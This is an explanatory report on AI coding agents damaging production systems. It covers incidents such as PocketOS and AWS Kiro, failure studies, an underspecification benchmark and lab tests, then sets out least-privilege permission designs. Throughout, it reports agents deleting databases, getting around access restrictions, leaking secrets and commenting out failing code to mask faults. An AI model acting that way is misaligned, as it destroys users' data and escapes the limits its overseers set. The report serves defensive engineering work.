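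The Financial Times's sources stress Kiro's decision to delete a production environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. If it did happen, "user error" leaves out the most unusual event of the day, because many engineers have more access than they should but very few respond to a fault by deleting the affected service. On this view, the loose permission was an old weakness that the agent turned into an outage. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which criticizes whoever let the agent work unattended as much as it criticizes the agent.

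Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. The sources also described a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls that claim "entirely false" as far as AWS is concerned. The argument resumed in March 2026 over separate failures of Amazon's shopping site and app. Nolan (2026) writes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was written for, according to CNBC. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that the cause was again a user error, which Amazon's own systems had allowed to spread too far.

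Crane blames the vendors. PocketOS had used the setup they recommended, a leading model in a popular tool with written safety rules in the project's configuration. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands destructive to production, but they did not stop this one. Railway let users undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if they made it in the dashboard, but not if it came through the API. Railway had evidence that this was dangerous. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway did not change this until the week of Crane's post, and a small customer cannot add a delay to someone else's API. Abdelwahab concedes most of the factual points, except those about narrower tokens and the fate of the backups.

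Crane's critics answer that PocketOS could have prevented the loss itself. It left a token with full access in a file that an agent could read. It also relied on backups that, as Crane acknowledges, would be deleted with the volume according to Railway's documentation, and its next best copy was three months old. One user in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, thought that anyone who keeps production keys out of random files should be fine. The critics have a strong case, because PocketOS could have kept the token out of that file and stored recent backups elsewhere before the incident, and neither precaution depended on the agent behaving well.

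Some critics, however, wrongly treat the agent's access to production as PocketOS's choice. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults the company for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment, and Freedom of the Press Foundation refers to a decision to grant the agent access. By Crane's account, the agent was working on a staging task and nobody chose to give it access to production. PocketOS assumed that its staging environment would contain the agent, but the agent could reach a token that gave access to everything.

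An accident of this kind requires both a harmful action and an open path to production, and much of this dispute mixes the two. The Financial Times's sources and Crane's complaint about Cursor concern the action, while Amazon, the critics and Crane's complaint about Railway concern the path. They can all be right about the same incident. The path deserves more attention in preventing accidents, because its owner can close it today and check that it is closed. It is less decisive in assigning responsibility, because a vendor that makes the safe option hard to find is partly responsible when a user chooses the unsafe one.

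Grigorev and Crane disagree sharply about blame, but they agree that protecting production can't depend on the agent's behavior. Grigorev calls his incident "my fault" and doesn't blame Claude, which had warned him against the shared setup. Crane writes that instructions to a model are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. Grigorev tells Rootly that a capable agent will often find a way around a blocked command, so it should have no access to production.

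### One change for each incident

The table lists only changes that would have prevented the damage even if the agent or person had made the same choices, which excludes clearer instructions, a more careful model and a more attentive user. For most of the incidents, several such changes were possible, and the table gives one that the affected company or its platform could have made beforehand.

| Incident | Single change | What would have happened | What it leaves open |
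|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A separate database for the agent to work on | The agent wipes test records | A faulty change can still reach customers at the next release |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A role without the right to delete the production environment | Kiro gets an error message | The agent may try something else that the role allows |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A separate Terraform project for the new website | `terraform destroy` removes only the new website | The same AWS login can still delete the course platform by other commands |
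| PocketOS, April 2026 | No Railway token in any file the agent can read | The agent cannot send the request, and the staging task stays unfinished | Anyone else who holds the token can delete the volume |
| The 87 tables, discussed by Prisma in July 2026 | A test database's address in the settings file | The agent drops 87 test tables | Someone may paste production's address back in for a quick repair |
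| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | A working backup, which someone has tested | The deletion still happens, but Mastiff restores the edit | The cause of the deletion |

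## How often agents overstep, and how badly

The available evidence shows fairly clearly which requests and which systems carry the most risk, but it does not show how many accidents a company should expect in a year if it gives a coding agent access to its systems. The evidence consists of failures that users chose to report, an experiment with vague requests, and tests that AI companies run on their own models.

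### 547 failures that users reported

Programmers often report problems with a tool in a public "issue" on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used a vote among three language models to pick out the issues that described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, ordinary bugs and feature requests presented as safety concerns, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

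The same three people sorted the failures by type, cause and severity. The first author drew up the categories and trained the other two on 100 issues. The two then independently sorted sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. These high scores show only that the raters read the reports alike, and all three relied on the user's account of what happened.

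The raters scored each failure's severity from 1 to 5. A critical failure (5) causes immediate, irreversible harm, and a high-severity failure (4) is severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. The raters scored 150 failures as critical and 176 as high, together nearly 60% of the total.

In 221 cases the agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint. In 134 it ran an irreversible command that deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. In 100 it got around an access restriction. A case can count in more than one category.

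Users lost data in 170 cases. That figure includes code and files on developers' own computers, so it doesn't show how many customer databases were lost. Another 48 cases cost the user money. In one of them, an agent deleted nothing but went well beyond its task by setting up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

The 547 failures are about 3% of the issues collected. People file issues when something bothers them, not when a session goes well, so this isn't the share of sessions that fail. Calculating that share would require the total number of sessions, which GitHub doesn't have.

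### Which tasks, and why

More than 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software. Of the bug-fixing failures, 65.1% were high or critical in severity, as were 68.4% of the setup failures. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation (making code faster) fell into the three milder levels.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from this that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits the severity figures. But bug fixing is also one of the most common tasks people give agents, so it would produce many reports even if it were no riskier than other work. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their counts cannot be used to calculate the chance of failure for any kind of task.

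The most common cause the raters identified, in 244 cases, was the agent dropping a user's constraint while pursuing the main goal. In 141 cases the agent treated something sensitive like any other file. One developer asked for help with a page returning an authorisation error, and the agent searched the developer's computer, took secrets from a settings file called `.env.server` and sent them out in a test request. In 122 cases the agent took a shortcut that removed the symptom, for example by turning failing code into comments so it no longer ran. In 105 cases it relied on information that was out of date or no longer in its working context, such as an eight-day-old notes file that no longer matched the live system.

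These causes are less certain than the counts of what happened, because public reports rarely include a full record of the session and some of the evidence is only the agent's own apology. When Al Hasan and Biswas looked more closely at 15 cases, they attributed nine to the model and six to the agent program around it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, also finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. A better model would therefore fix some of these failures, but probably not all of them.

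The reports run only to January 2026, so they provide little evidence about current models. Monthly counts of failure types roughly doubled between June and July 2025 and stayed high, but the number of people using agents was also growing, and nobody can tell from issue reports alone how much of the increase came from that growth.

### An experiment with vague requests

Ji and colleagues tested how the wording of a request affects what an agent does, which reported failures cannot show. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 operational tasks, such as deleting an old test package, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. They wrote each request in 32 ways but kept the files, tools and correct action the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour had to come from the wording.

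The wording varies in three respects:

- **Intent:** how clearly the user states what to do, in four steps. The vaguer versions leave out context and add hints that the system is live.
- **Target:** how precisely the user identifies the object, also in four steps, from a full and unique name to a phrase that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius:** whether the request describes a contained, low-impact place or a shared or production one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone.

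Four steps of intent, four of target and two of blast radius give 32 wordings, or 2,208 requests across the 69 tasks.

One task is to delete a temporary sample of a dataset. Suppose the storage holds two such samples: `tmp-0412`, which the user has finished with, and `tmp-0419`, which a colleague still needs. The requests below are invented to show how the scheme works.

| What changes | Request |
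|---|---|
| Nothing: the clearest version | "Delete the sample `tmp-0412` from the development storage." |
| Target | "Delete the old sample from the development storage." |
| Intent | "`tmp-0412` shouldn't still be there, and we go live tomorrow." |
| Blast radius | "Delete the sample `tmp-0412` from the storage that all teams share." |
| All of them | "The old sample shouldn't still be in the storage that all teams share, and we go live tomorrow." |

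The correct action is always to delete `tmp-0412` and nothing else. After each run, a program compares the storage with its state before the run and checks the record of commands. If only `tmp-0412` is gone, the run is a safe success. If the agent deleted `tmp-0419` instead, it hit the wrong target. If it deleted everything whose name begins with `tmp-`, it went over scope and also hit a wrong target, even though the right file was among those deleted. Ji and colleagues count a run with either error as an overstep. The scoring uses no AI model to judge whether an action was safe, so anyone who repeats it gets the same answer.

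If the agent changes nothing, a language model classifies the agent's last message as a question, a refusal, or a description of a plan. A person who checked 100 of these classifications found seven messages too unclear to label and agreed with the model on 85 of the other 93.

### Two ways to count an overstep

The experiment covered five combinations of agent program and model. One of the programs, OpenCode, can run models from different companies, so the experiment could test the same model in two programs.

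| Agent program and model | Runs in which it acted | Oversteps, share of all runs | Oversteps, share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

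Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", which makes it easy to misquote.

The share of all runs is the chance that one of these requests ended in an overstep. The share of runs with an action is the chance of an overstep when the agent changed something. DeepSeek-v4 looks by far the worst on the first measure but is level with the best on the second. It overstepped more often mainly because it almost always acted. It also had the most safe successes, 36.8% of all runs, so a company that measured only finished work would have picked the model that overstepped most often.

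Neither range is a forecast for ordinary work, because the experiment weights all 32 wordings equally and only two of them fully state both the intent and the target. A team would see fewer oversteps if it always named the exact object, and might see more if it wrote requests like "clean up the old stuff".

### The target matters most

Among runs in which an agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the request fully named its target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. In the same runs, wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%, and over-scope actions from 31.4% to 87.0%. These figures combine all five configurations and are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more runs.

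The fall to 8.6% is partly a result of the test's design. If a request fits several objects, an agent that acts without asking has to guess, and even a very capable model will often guess wrong. The more telling result is that agents still acted in about 60% of runs when the target was at its vaguest, compared with about 71% when it was named. Oversteps therefore rose from about 23% to about 54% of all runs.

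Even when the request named the target, nearly a third of actions overstepped, mostly because the agent did more than the task required. Some of those requests were vague about the intent, which had a separate, weaker effect. Safe successes fell from 50.9% of runs with an action when the intent was clearest to 29.4% when it was vaguest.

For the booking company, "Delete the test bookings" is therefore a much more dangerous request than one that names the staging database and the table, but the product manager may not know those names.

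### Warnings of wider damage changed little

The agents were barely more cautious when a mistake would affect everyone. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained environment and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Among the runs with an action, 42.4% were safe successes in contained environments and 43.0% in shared or production ones. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs.

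The effect of blast radius was close to zero in all five configurations, but this result needs some caution. Blast radius had only two levels, so the contrast was weaker than for the target. The surroundings also stayed the same, so an agent that inspected them would have found no new sign of danger beyond the words. Even so, a note in a request that says "careful, this is production" should not count as much of a safeguard.

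The rate of over-scope actions varied widely with the kind of system, regardless of the wording. When the task was to change one separate object, such as a code branch or a build file, agents took over-scope actions in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the type of object. The rate was 59.8% in deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% in infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call shared control planes, which are settings that govern many services at once. Deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch. But an agent asked to silence one alert has to change a shared setting, and if it writes the rule too broadly, it can silence the alerts for every service, and nobody will notice the next fault.

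The infrastructure figure is rough because it rests on few tasks, and Ji and colleagues treat it as a trend. They also admit that the narrowest acceptable action is debatable for some tasks. But the gap between the two kinds of system is so wide that even a good deal of error wouldn't close it. None of the 69 tasks is to delete customer records from a database, so the experiment doesn't show directly where the booking company's accident would fall.

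### How often the agents asked

Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the user a question in 44.5% of all runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The program also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its maker's own program, but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this separately. Models rarely refused outright, never in more than 2.5% of runs.

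The agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent had a less consistent effect. In Claude Code, the share of runs in which Haiku asked a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the intent became less clear, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. A possible reason is that an agent can easily see what to ask when the target is missing, such as which of two files the user means, but not when the intent is vague.

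Whether an agent asks before acting depends partly on which product a company chooses, which it can decide before granting any access. But asking helps only if the user can answer. A product manager who is asked "staging or production?" has a chance to prevent the accident only if they understand the difference.

### What the experiment leaves out

Ji and colleagues let the agents run every command without a person's approval. That suits a test of the model's own judgment, but many companies keep an approval step. The agents also worked in isolated containers, and some of their tools were imitations of heavier ones. A real workplace has more clues about what a user means, such as earlier messages, and more ways for things to go wrong.

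Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are smaller and cheaper than their makers' strongest models. A stronger model might notice more often that a request could refer to either of two objects, but it might also be better at finding a plausible reason to pick one and go ahead. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, which is a reason not to assume that models better at finishing tasks are less likely to overstep.

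### A security vendor's count

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 cases in which AI systems harmed an organisation without any attacker. This is the most quoted number in this area and probably the one that needs the most care. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security products, including controls for AI agents.

Researchers gathered 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, 188 of which involved no attacker.

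The collection's details are not entirely consistent. Its categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither 188 nor 344. It describes the 188 as cases of direct harm without an attacker in one place and as cases that involved production environments in another, which is not the same thing. It also covers more than coding agents, including robotaxis that stranded passengers, and repeats the mistaken report that PocketOS permanently lost recent data.

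Deletion was the largest single type, with 65 incidents involving databases, files, code or cloud resources. Another 30 incidents disrupted a service or something physical. A further 23 did damage that nobody could see at first, such as invented records that passed for real data. A count of public incidents is likely to miss most cases of that kind.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies, but more journalists and users were also looking for such stories by then, and they have no figure for total use to compare it with. Some of their cases come from the same GitHub pages that Al Hasan and Biswas searched, so adding the two totals could count some cases twice.

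### The laboratories' own tests

AI companies publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it. These tests cover newer and stronger models than UnderspecBench does, but each company designs the tests for the models it sells.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model acts beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0% of cases.

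A model that scores 0% on one test may still overstep in other settings. OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, which are closer to everyday work. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra still produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly less likely" to take potentially destructive actions, which it says include data loss and excessive access.

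*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports destructive behaviour in 18% to 25% of that model's tests in Claude Code settings. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's volume, was 40% to 48%. The testers wrote the beginning of each model's output ("prefill conditions"), so the results are useful for comparing the two models but are weak evidence of how often either would do damage without that prefilled text.

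In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Claude Fable 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware these actions are transgressive. If that reading is right, a lack of information about what is off limits does not explain them.

The notes on Mythos Preview also give the closest available figure for how often agents overstep. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). An agent may produce hundreds of outputs for one request. At 300 outputs per request, a rate of 0.01% would mean one such event in about 33 requests. The measured rate is lower than 0.01%, and getting around a restriction often does no harm, but the monitoring counts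 only the cases it detects.

Some agent safety tests measure risks other than accidental damage. The agentic safety tests that Anthropic summarised for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 covered misuse and attacks, including malicious requests, influence campaigns and planted instructions. A model could pass all of them and still delete the wrong table while helping a product manager with a legitimate task.

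New models often come out before users have much experience with the previous ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, five months after the card for Mythos 5. Buyers should therefore check the destructive-action results for the exact version they are considering.

### Rates, people and non-engineers

None of these sources gives an accident rate per hour of use or per thousand tasks. The two incident counts don't include a figure for total use. The experiment does, but its tasks were deliberately chosen to be awkward. The laboratories' figures come from constructed tests or are counts of single outputs.

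Public reports are also a skewed sample, because users must notice the damage and be willing to describe it publicly. They are more likely to notice and angrily report a deleted project than a wrong number in a table, which may go unnoticed for months. A large company that restores a database overnight has good reason to keep quiet about it. Reported cases are therefore likely to be worse than the average accident and far fewer than the real total. Al Hasan and Biswas say that their collection probably underrepresents company systems, which matter most here.

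The studies also did not test engineers on the same vague requests, and some engineers would probably have guessed too. The evidence therefore does not show whether an agent is more or less careful than the person it replaces. Even an agent that was just as careful with each command could cause more accidents in a week, because it sends many more commands.

No source separates non-engineers from engineers. People who write detailed GitHub issues are probably mostly developers, while a founder who loses a prototype's database is more likely to complain to the vendor or on social media. The best clue, though indirect, is that UnderspecBench found the largest effect for vague targets. A person who doesn't know which database is live will struggle to name the right one. Non-engineers' requests are therefore probably riskier, but that would need testing.

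A company can act without the missing rates. Jarmak argues in a review that engineering controls can come before evidence of how common a failure is. A role that cannot delete bookings blocks the deletion whether an agent would attempt it once in a hundred requests or once in a million. The rate matters more for controls that add a delay every time, such as having a colleague approve each change, because the company has to weigh that delay against the accidents it prevents.

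## Setting permissions for people and agents

At a company as small as the booking company, an engineer can probably set up permissions in a few days. The order matters, because a new token with limited access adds little protection while a password with unlimited access is still stored in a file next to it.

### Finding the credentials and cancelling them

The engineer starts by listing every credential within reach of the product manager's laptop. The search has to go beyond the project folder, because an agent can open any file that its user can open. It also has to cover the outside services that the agent connects to. The list might look like this:

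| Where the credential is | What it opens | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| The project's settings file | The production database, with the website's own login | Changes the password and puts staging's address in the file |
| The cloud provider's command-line tool | Every server the company rents | Signs the laptop out |
| A script in an old folder | The company's web domains, and everything else in the hosting account | Cancels the token |
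| The agent's database connector | Production, with the right to write | Reconnects it to staging |
| The login for the shared code | The code and, through it, the deployment pipeline | Keeps it, but makes the pipeline wait for a review |
| The browser | The live website's admin page | Keeps it for the product manager, and gives the agent no access to that browser |

Deleting a password from a file does not cancel it. Colleagues may have copies, and the code's history may still contain the old version of the file. The engineer therefore cancels the password at the database, which makes every copy useless at once. The website uses the same password, so the engineer first has to create a new login for the website and switch the website to it. Otherwise, the booking site will go down when the old password is cancelled.

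Goel's experiment offers a little evidence that removing credentials need not hinder an agent. In one scenario, the agent had secrets in its environment variables, which are named values that a computer passes to the programs it starts, and it exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, the agent exposed none, as expected, and it still finished its task every time. However, ten runs of one small task are weak evidence about work that needs a live system.

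### A separate identity for the agent

The engineer then gives the agent its own account, with its own role. An agent without its own account works under its operator's login and has all of the operator's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did before the Cost Explorer interruption. With separate accounts, the company can also cut off the agent without locking out the product manager, and can see in the database's log which of them sent each command.

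An agent account can also have too much access. Goel describes agents that serve a whole organisation under one company login with broad permissions. An employee without access to a code repository can get the code by asking such an agent to fetch it. One safeguard in NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls* addresses this by preventing chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it.

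The safest rule is to let an agent do only what both its own role and its user's permissions allow. For example, if the product manager can read bookings and payments, and the agent's role can read and delete bookings, the agent should only be able to read bookings when working for the product manager. Some services support on-behalf-of tokens, which carry the user's identity and limit the agent to the user's permissions. The agent's own role must still set a limit, because the token alone would let the agent do everything the user can.

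None of this helps if the agent can pick up its operator's credentials from the same laptop. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform* describes a way to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. Employees without programming experience use the platform to build internal tools with an agent that runs in a closed container. When the agent's code sends a request to another service, a program outside the container intercepts it, checks whether the destination is allowed and adds the credential. The agent never holds the credential, so it can't copy it into a file or send it anywhere. It can still do whatever the credential permits at an approved destination, so the credential needs limits of its own. Cloudflare sells the parts for this design, but the design doesn't depend on its products.

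### Limited tokens and read-only access

An agent's token should work in one environment, permit one kind of operation and expire soon. A token for staging cannot harm production, though it might allow the agent to wipe staging. A token that can only edit web domains cannot delete a database in either environment. If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file next month cannot use it. Expiry offers no protection during that hour, however, and an agent can delete a database in seconds.

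Creating tokens by hand every hour is impractical, so the company needs a service that issues one when an agent's session starts and cancels it when the session ends. Goel lists having to run this service as one of the drawbacks of limited tokens, along with the tasks that become awkward when a token's permissions are too narrow.

Most people at the booking company never need to connect to the production database. Those who do usually need to look something up. An engineer who wants to know why a customer paid twice has to see the real records, because the staging copy may not contain that booking. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a new role cannot read or change other people's tables until someone grants it the right. One line is enough for looking things up:

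`GRANT SELECT ON bookings TO support_reader;`

If anyone using that role sends `DELETE FROM bookings;`, PostgreSQL returns `ERROR: permission denied for table bookings`. The role must not own the table, because an owner can grant itself any right over it.

Read-only access still carries some risk. A slow search can slow down the live site, and any customer names an agent reads become part of the text it sends to the model. Engineers can avoid the slowdown by sending searches to a replica, a second database that continuously copies production and accepts no other changes. But the replica contains the same names, so the role also needs to block access to the columns that hold personal details.

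### An emergency route

Sooner or later an engineer will have to change production data by hand. If the company has no official way to do this, somebody will keep a private copy of a powerful password. A workable route could run as follows:

1. The engineer asks for the right to write and names the fault.
2. A colleague confirms, and the issuing service creates a credential that works for one hour.
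3. The database records every command under the engineer's name, in a log that the engineer cannot edit.
4. After an hour, the service cancels the credential and closes any connection that is still open.

People easily forget the last part of step 4. PostgreSQL checks whether a password has expired only at login, so a session the engineer left open overnight would still accept commands in the morning. The company should also rehearse the route before an emergency, in case the approval message goes to someone who has left.

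### The booking company's rules

These permissions are easier to check when they are all in one place. A model called attribute-based access control (ABAC) provides a format for this. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it in NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*. Under this model, a program decides each request by comparing up to four kinds of attribute with the organisation's rules:

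- **Subject:** who or what makes the request, which can be a person, a device or a program acting for a person.
- **Action:** the operation requested, such as reading or deleting.
- **Object:** the thing acted on, such as a file or a table.
- **Environment:** the circumstances, such as the time, the network or the state of the device.

The table below calls the circumstances "conditions" instead of "environment" to avoid confusion with development environments. Whether a database is staging or production is an attribute of the object, not a condition.

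NHIMG, which publishes on the identities of programs and AI agents, points out that the program evaluates all the attributes together in a single decision. The agent is allowed to delete things, and an engineer is sometimes allowed to delete production bookings, but neither permission lets the agent delete production bookings.

| Line | Subject | Action | Object | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
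| 1 | Product manager | Read, add, change, delete | Development and staging copies | None | Allow |
| 2 | Product manager | Read | Production bookings, without personal details | Company laptop | Allow |
| 3 | Agent | Read, add, change, delete | Development and staging copies | Token less than an hour old; the user may do the same | Allow |
| 4 | Agent | Anything | Production | None | Refuse |
| 5 | Engineer | Read | Production | Company laptop | Allow |
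| 6 | Engineer | Add, change, delete | Production | Named fault, colleague's approval, one hour at most | Allow and log |
| 7 | Deployment pipeline | Install a version, change the layout of tables | Production | Change reviewed and tests passed | Allow and log |
| 8 | Anyone | Anything else | Anything | None | Refuse |

Suppose the product manager asks the agent again to "Delete the test bookings", and someone has put production's address back in the settings file. The agent tries to run `DELETE FROM bookings;` on production under its own login. Line 3 covers only the development and staging copies, so it does not apply, and line 4 forbids the deletion. In practice, the agent couldn't even send the command, because the engineer never created a login for it on the production database.

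Line 8 would also have refused the deletion. Line 4 protects against somebody later adding a line that lets "all staff accounts" change bookings when the agent's account happens to count as staff. In systems where a refusal overrides a permission, line 4 would still apply.

If the settings file holds staging's address, as it should, line 3 allows the same command, and the product manager gets the empty staging copy they wanted. The rules can still permit an unwise deletion. If a colleague had spent the morning preparing practice bookings on staging, line 3 would let the agent delete those as well.

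The permissions in the table also fail if an agent uses a person's login. If an agent runs under the engineer's account during an emergency, line 6 applies to it, and the database will let it delete data. Engineers should therefore type emergency commands themselves. A company that wants agents to investigate live faults could change line 4 to let them read from a replica, without giving them the power to repair anything.

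A small company can enforce these rules without special software. Ordinary database roles can enforce most of the rules in lines 1 to 5. The service that issues credentials checks the age of tokens and the conditions in line 6, and the pipeline's settings cover line 7.

### Two dropped tables and no incident

An agent can have too much access for months without doing any harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) proposes a way to record and fix excess access before it causes an accident. A public catalogue gives each known flaw in a software product a CVE number, but excess access doesn't get one because every product involved may be working as documented.

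The paper, published in August 2026, compares an agent's mandate with its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent is supposed to accomplish, based on evidence such as the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. That evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, in which case a person reviews it. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause through its tools, credentials and connections, within the controls that limit them. An agent assigned to fix a spelling mistake might have the effective authority to delete production tables, even though doing so is far outside its mandate.

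Salomon and colleagues describe an anonymous organisation where three developers on one team had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the constant confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials for production databases. While the developers were debugging, two of the agents sent `DROP TABLE` commands to production. Both commands targeted scratch tables that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild. The organisation lost no production data.

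Reviewers checked the agents' settings, session records and database logs, and concluded that the two deletion commands matched the intended work. The deletions weren't security incidents under the organisation's criteria, because they were authorised and caused no harm. That verdict was fair, and the deletions weren't accidents either, since the developers wanted the tables gone. But no control distinguished a scratch table from the customer table before a command ran, so the customers' data was safe only because the agents chose the right tables.

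Closing the two alerts alone would have left the same access in place for the next task. Salomon and colleagues recommend recording the access itself as a weakness, with an owner and a review date, and keeping the record open until someone has fixed it or formally accepted the risk. Here they suggest read-only production access by default, temporary elevation when someone needs more, and extra authorisation before any change to the structure of production tables. To close the record, someone has to test every affected configuration and confirm that production now blocks such a command or holds it for approval. A month without another `DROP TABLE` would prove little, because the next task might lead the agent to a different destructive command.

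The case rests on confidential records, so outsiders cannot check it, and it does not show how common such gaps are. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They predict that reducing an agent's authority prevents more kinds of risky action than a rule that looks for one particular command. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. They also acknowledge that excess access is an old problem with a new name. The test for closing a record is probably the most useful part, and any company can adopt it without the rest of the scheme.

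### What the standards require

NIST's catalogue contains the relevant requirements for US federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that predates coding agents but fits them well. Additions to the control call for regular reviews of who still needs which privileges and for a log of privileged operations. NIST recommends the log because authorised people may misuse these operations "either intentionally or unintentionally".

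Control CM-5 requires organisations to define, approve and enforce limits on who may change a system. One addition to CM-5 limits and periodically reviews the right to change production, partly because developers may not know which other work depends on a component. Another requires two qualified people to approve and carry out selected changes. An addition to a different control, CM-4, requires changes to be tested in an environment separate enough from the live system that nothing done there affects production.

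The current edition is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its latest listed release, 5.2.0 of August 2025, did not change any of these controls. NIST is also preparing versions of the catalogue for AI systems, described in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. It renamed that project in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The versions for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals, so organisations have to work out for themselves how to apply the general controls to agents.

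ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and auditors can certify that companies meet it. Its control 8.31, as quoted in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*, reads in full: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." The 2022 text still applies. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024) is an amendment about climate action, and *ISO 27001*, a guide by the compliance firm Bright Defense updated in August 2026, confirms there is no 2026 edition.

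A companion standard, ISO 27002, explains how to do this. According to ISMS.online's *Ensuring Secure Separation of Development, Test, and Production Environments*, it advises against letting any one person change both development and production, or run tests in production, without prior approval. An engineer's login that works in both environments already conflicts with this advice, and the risk is greater when an agent uses that login.

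According to Advisera's *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 8.31*, the control is meant to protect production from intentional or unintentional modification, and auditors can be expected to check whether the environments are "effectively separated". A company with a production password on every laptop would struggle to show this, even if it kept separate databases for development and production. Some public bodies wrote stricter rules long before coding agents existed. Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, a US state standard from 2008, prohibits developers' access to production or limits it to troubleshooting, with all activity recorded. It also requires different passwords for production and development.

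### How permissions go wrong

Excess access causes no error messages, so someone has to look for it. The most direct way is to try things that should fail. For example, an engineer can try to list the production databases with the agent's staging token. If a list comes back, the token covers more than staging and may cover the whole account, as PocketOS's did. To test whether the token can delete data, the engineer should create an empty table and try to delete that, so that no real bookings are lost if the deletion succeeds.

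Keys left in files are easier to spot by checking the production database's log than by searching the files. The website's login should connect only from the website's servers, so if the log shows it connecting from the office network or someone's home, a person or an agent is using a copied password. Programs that search files for text formatted like a key can find many of the copies, but they may miss a simple password that looks like an ordinary word.

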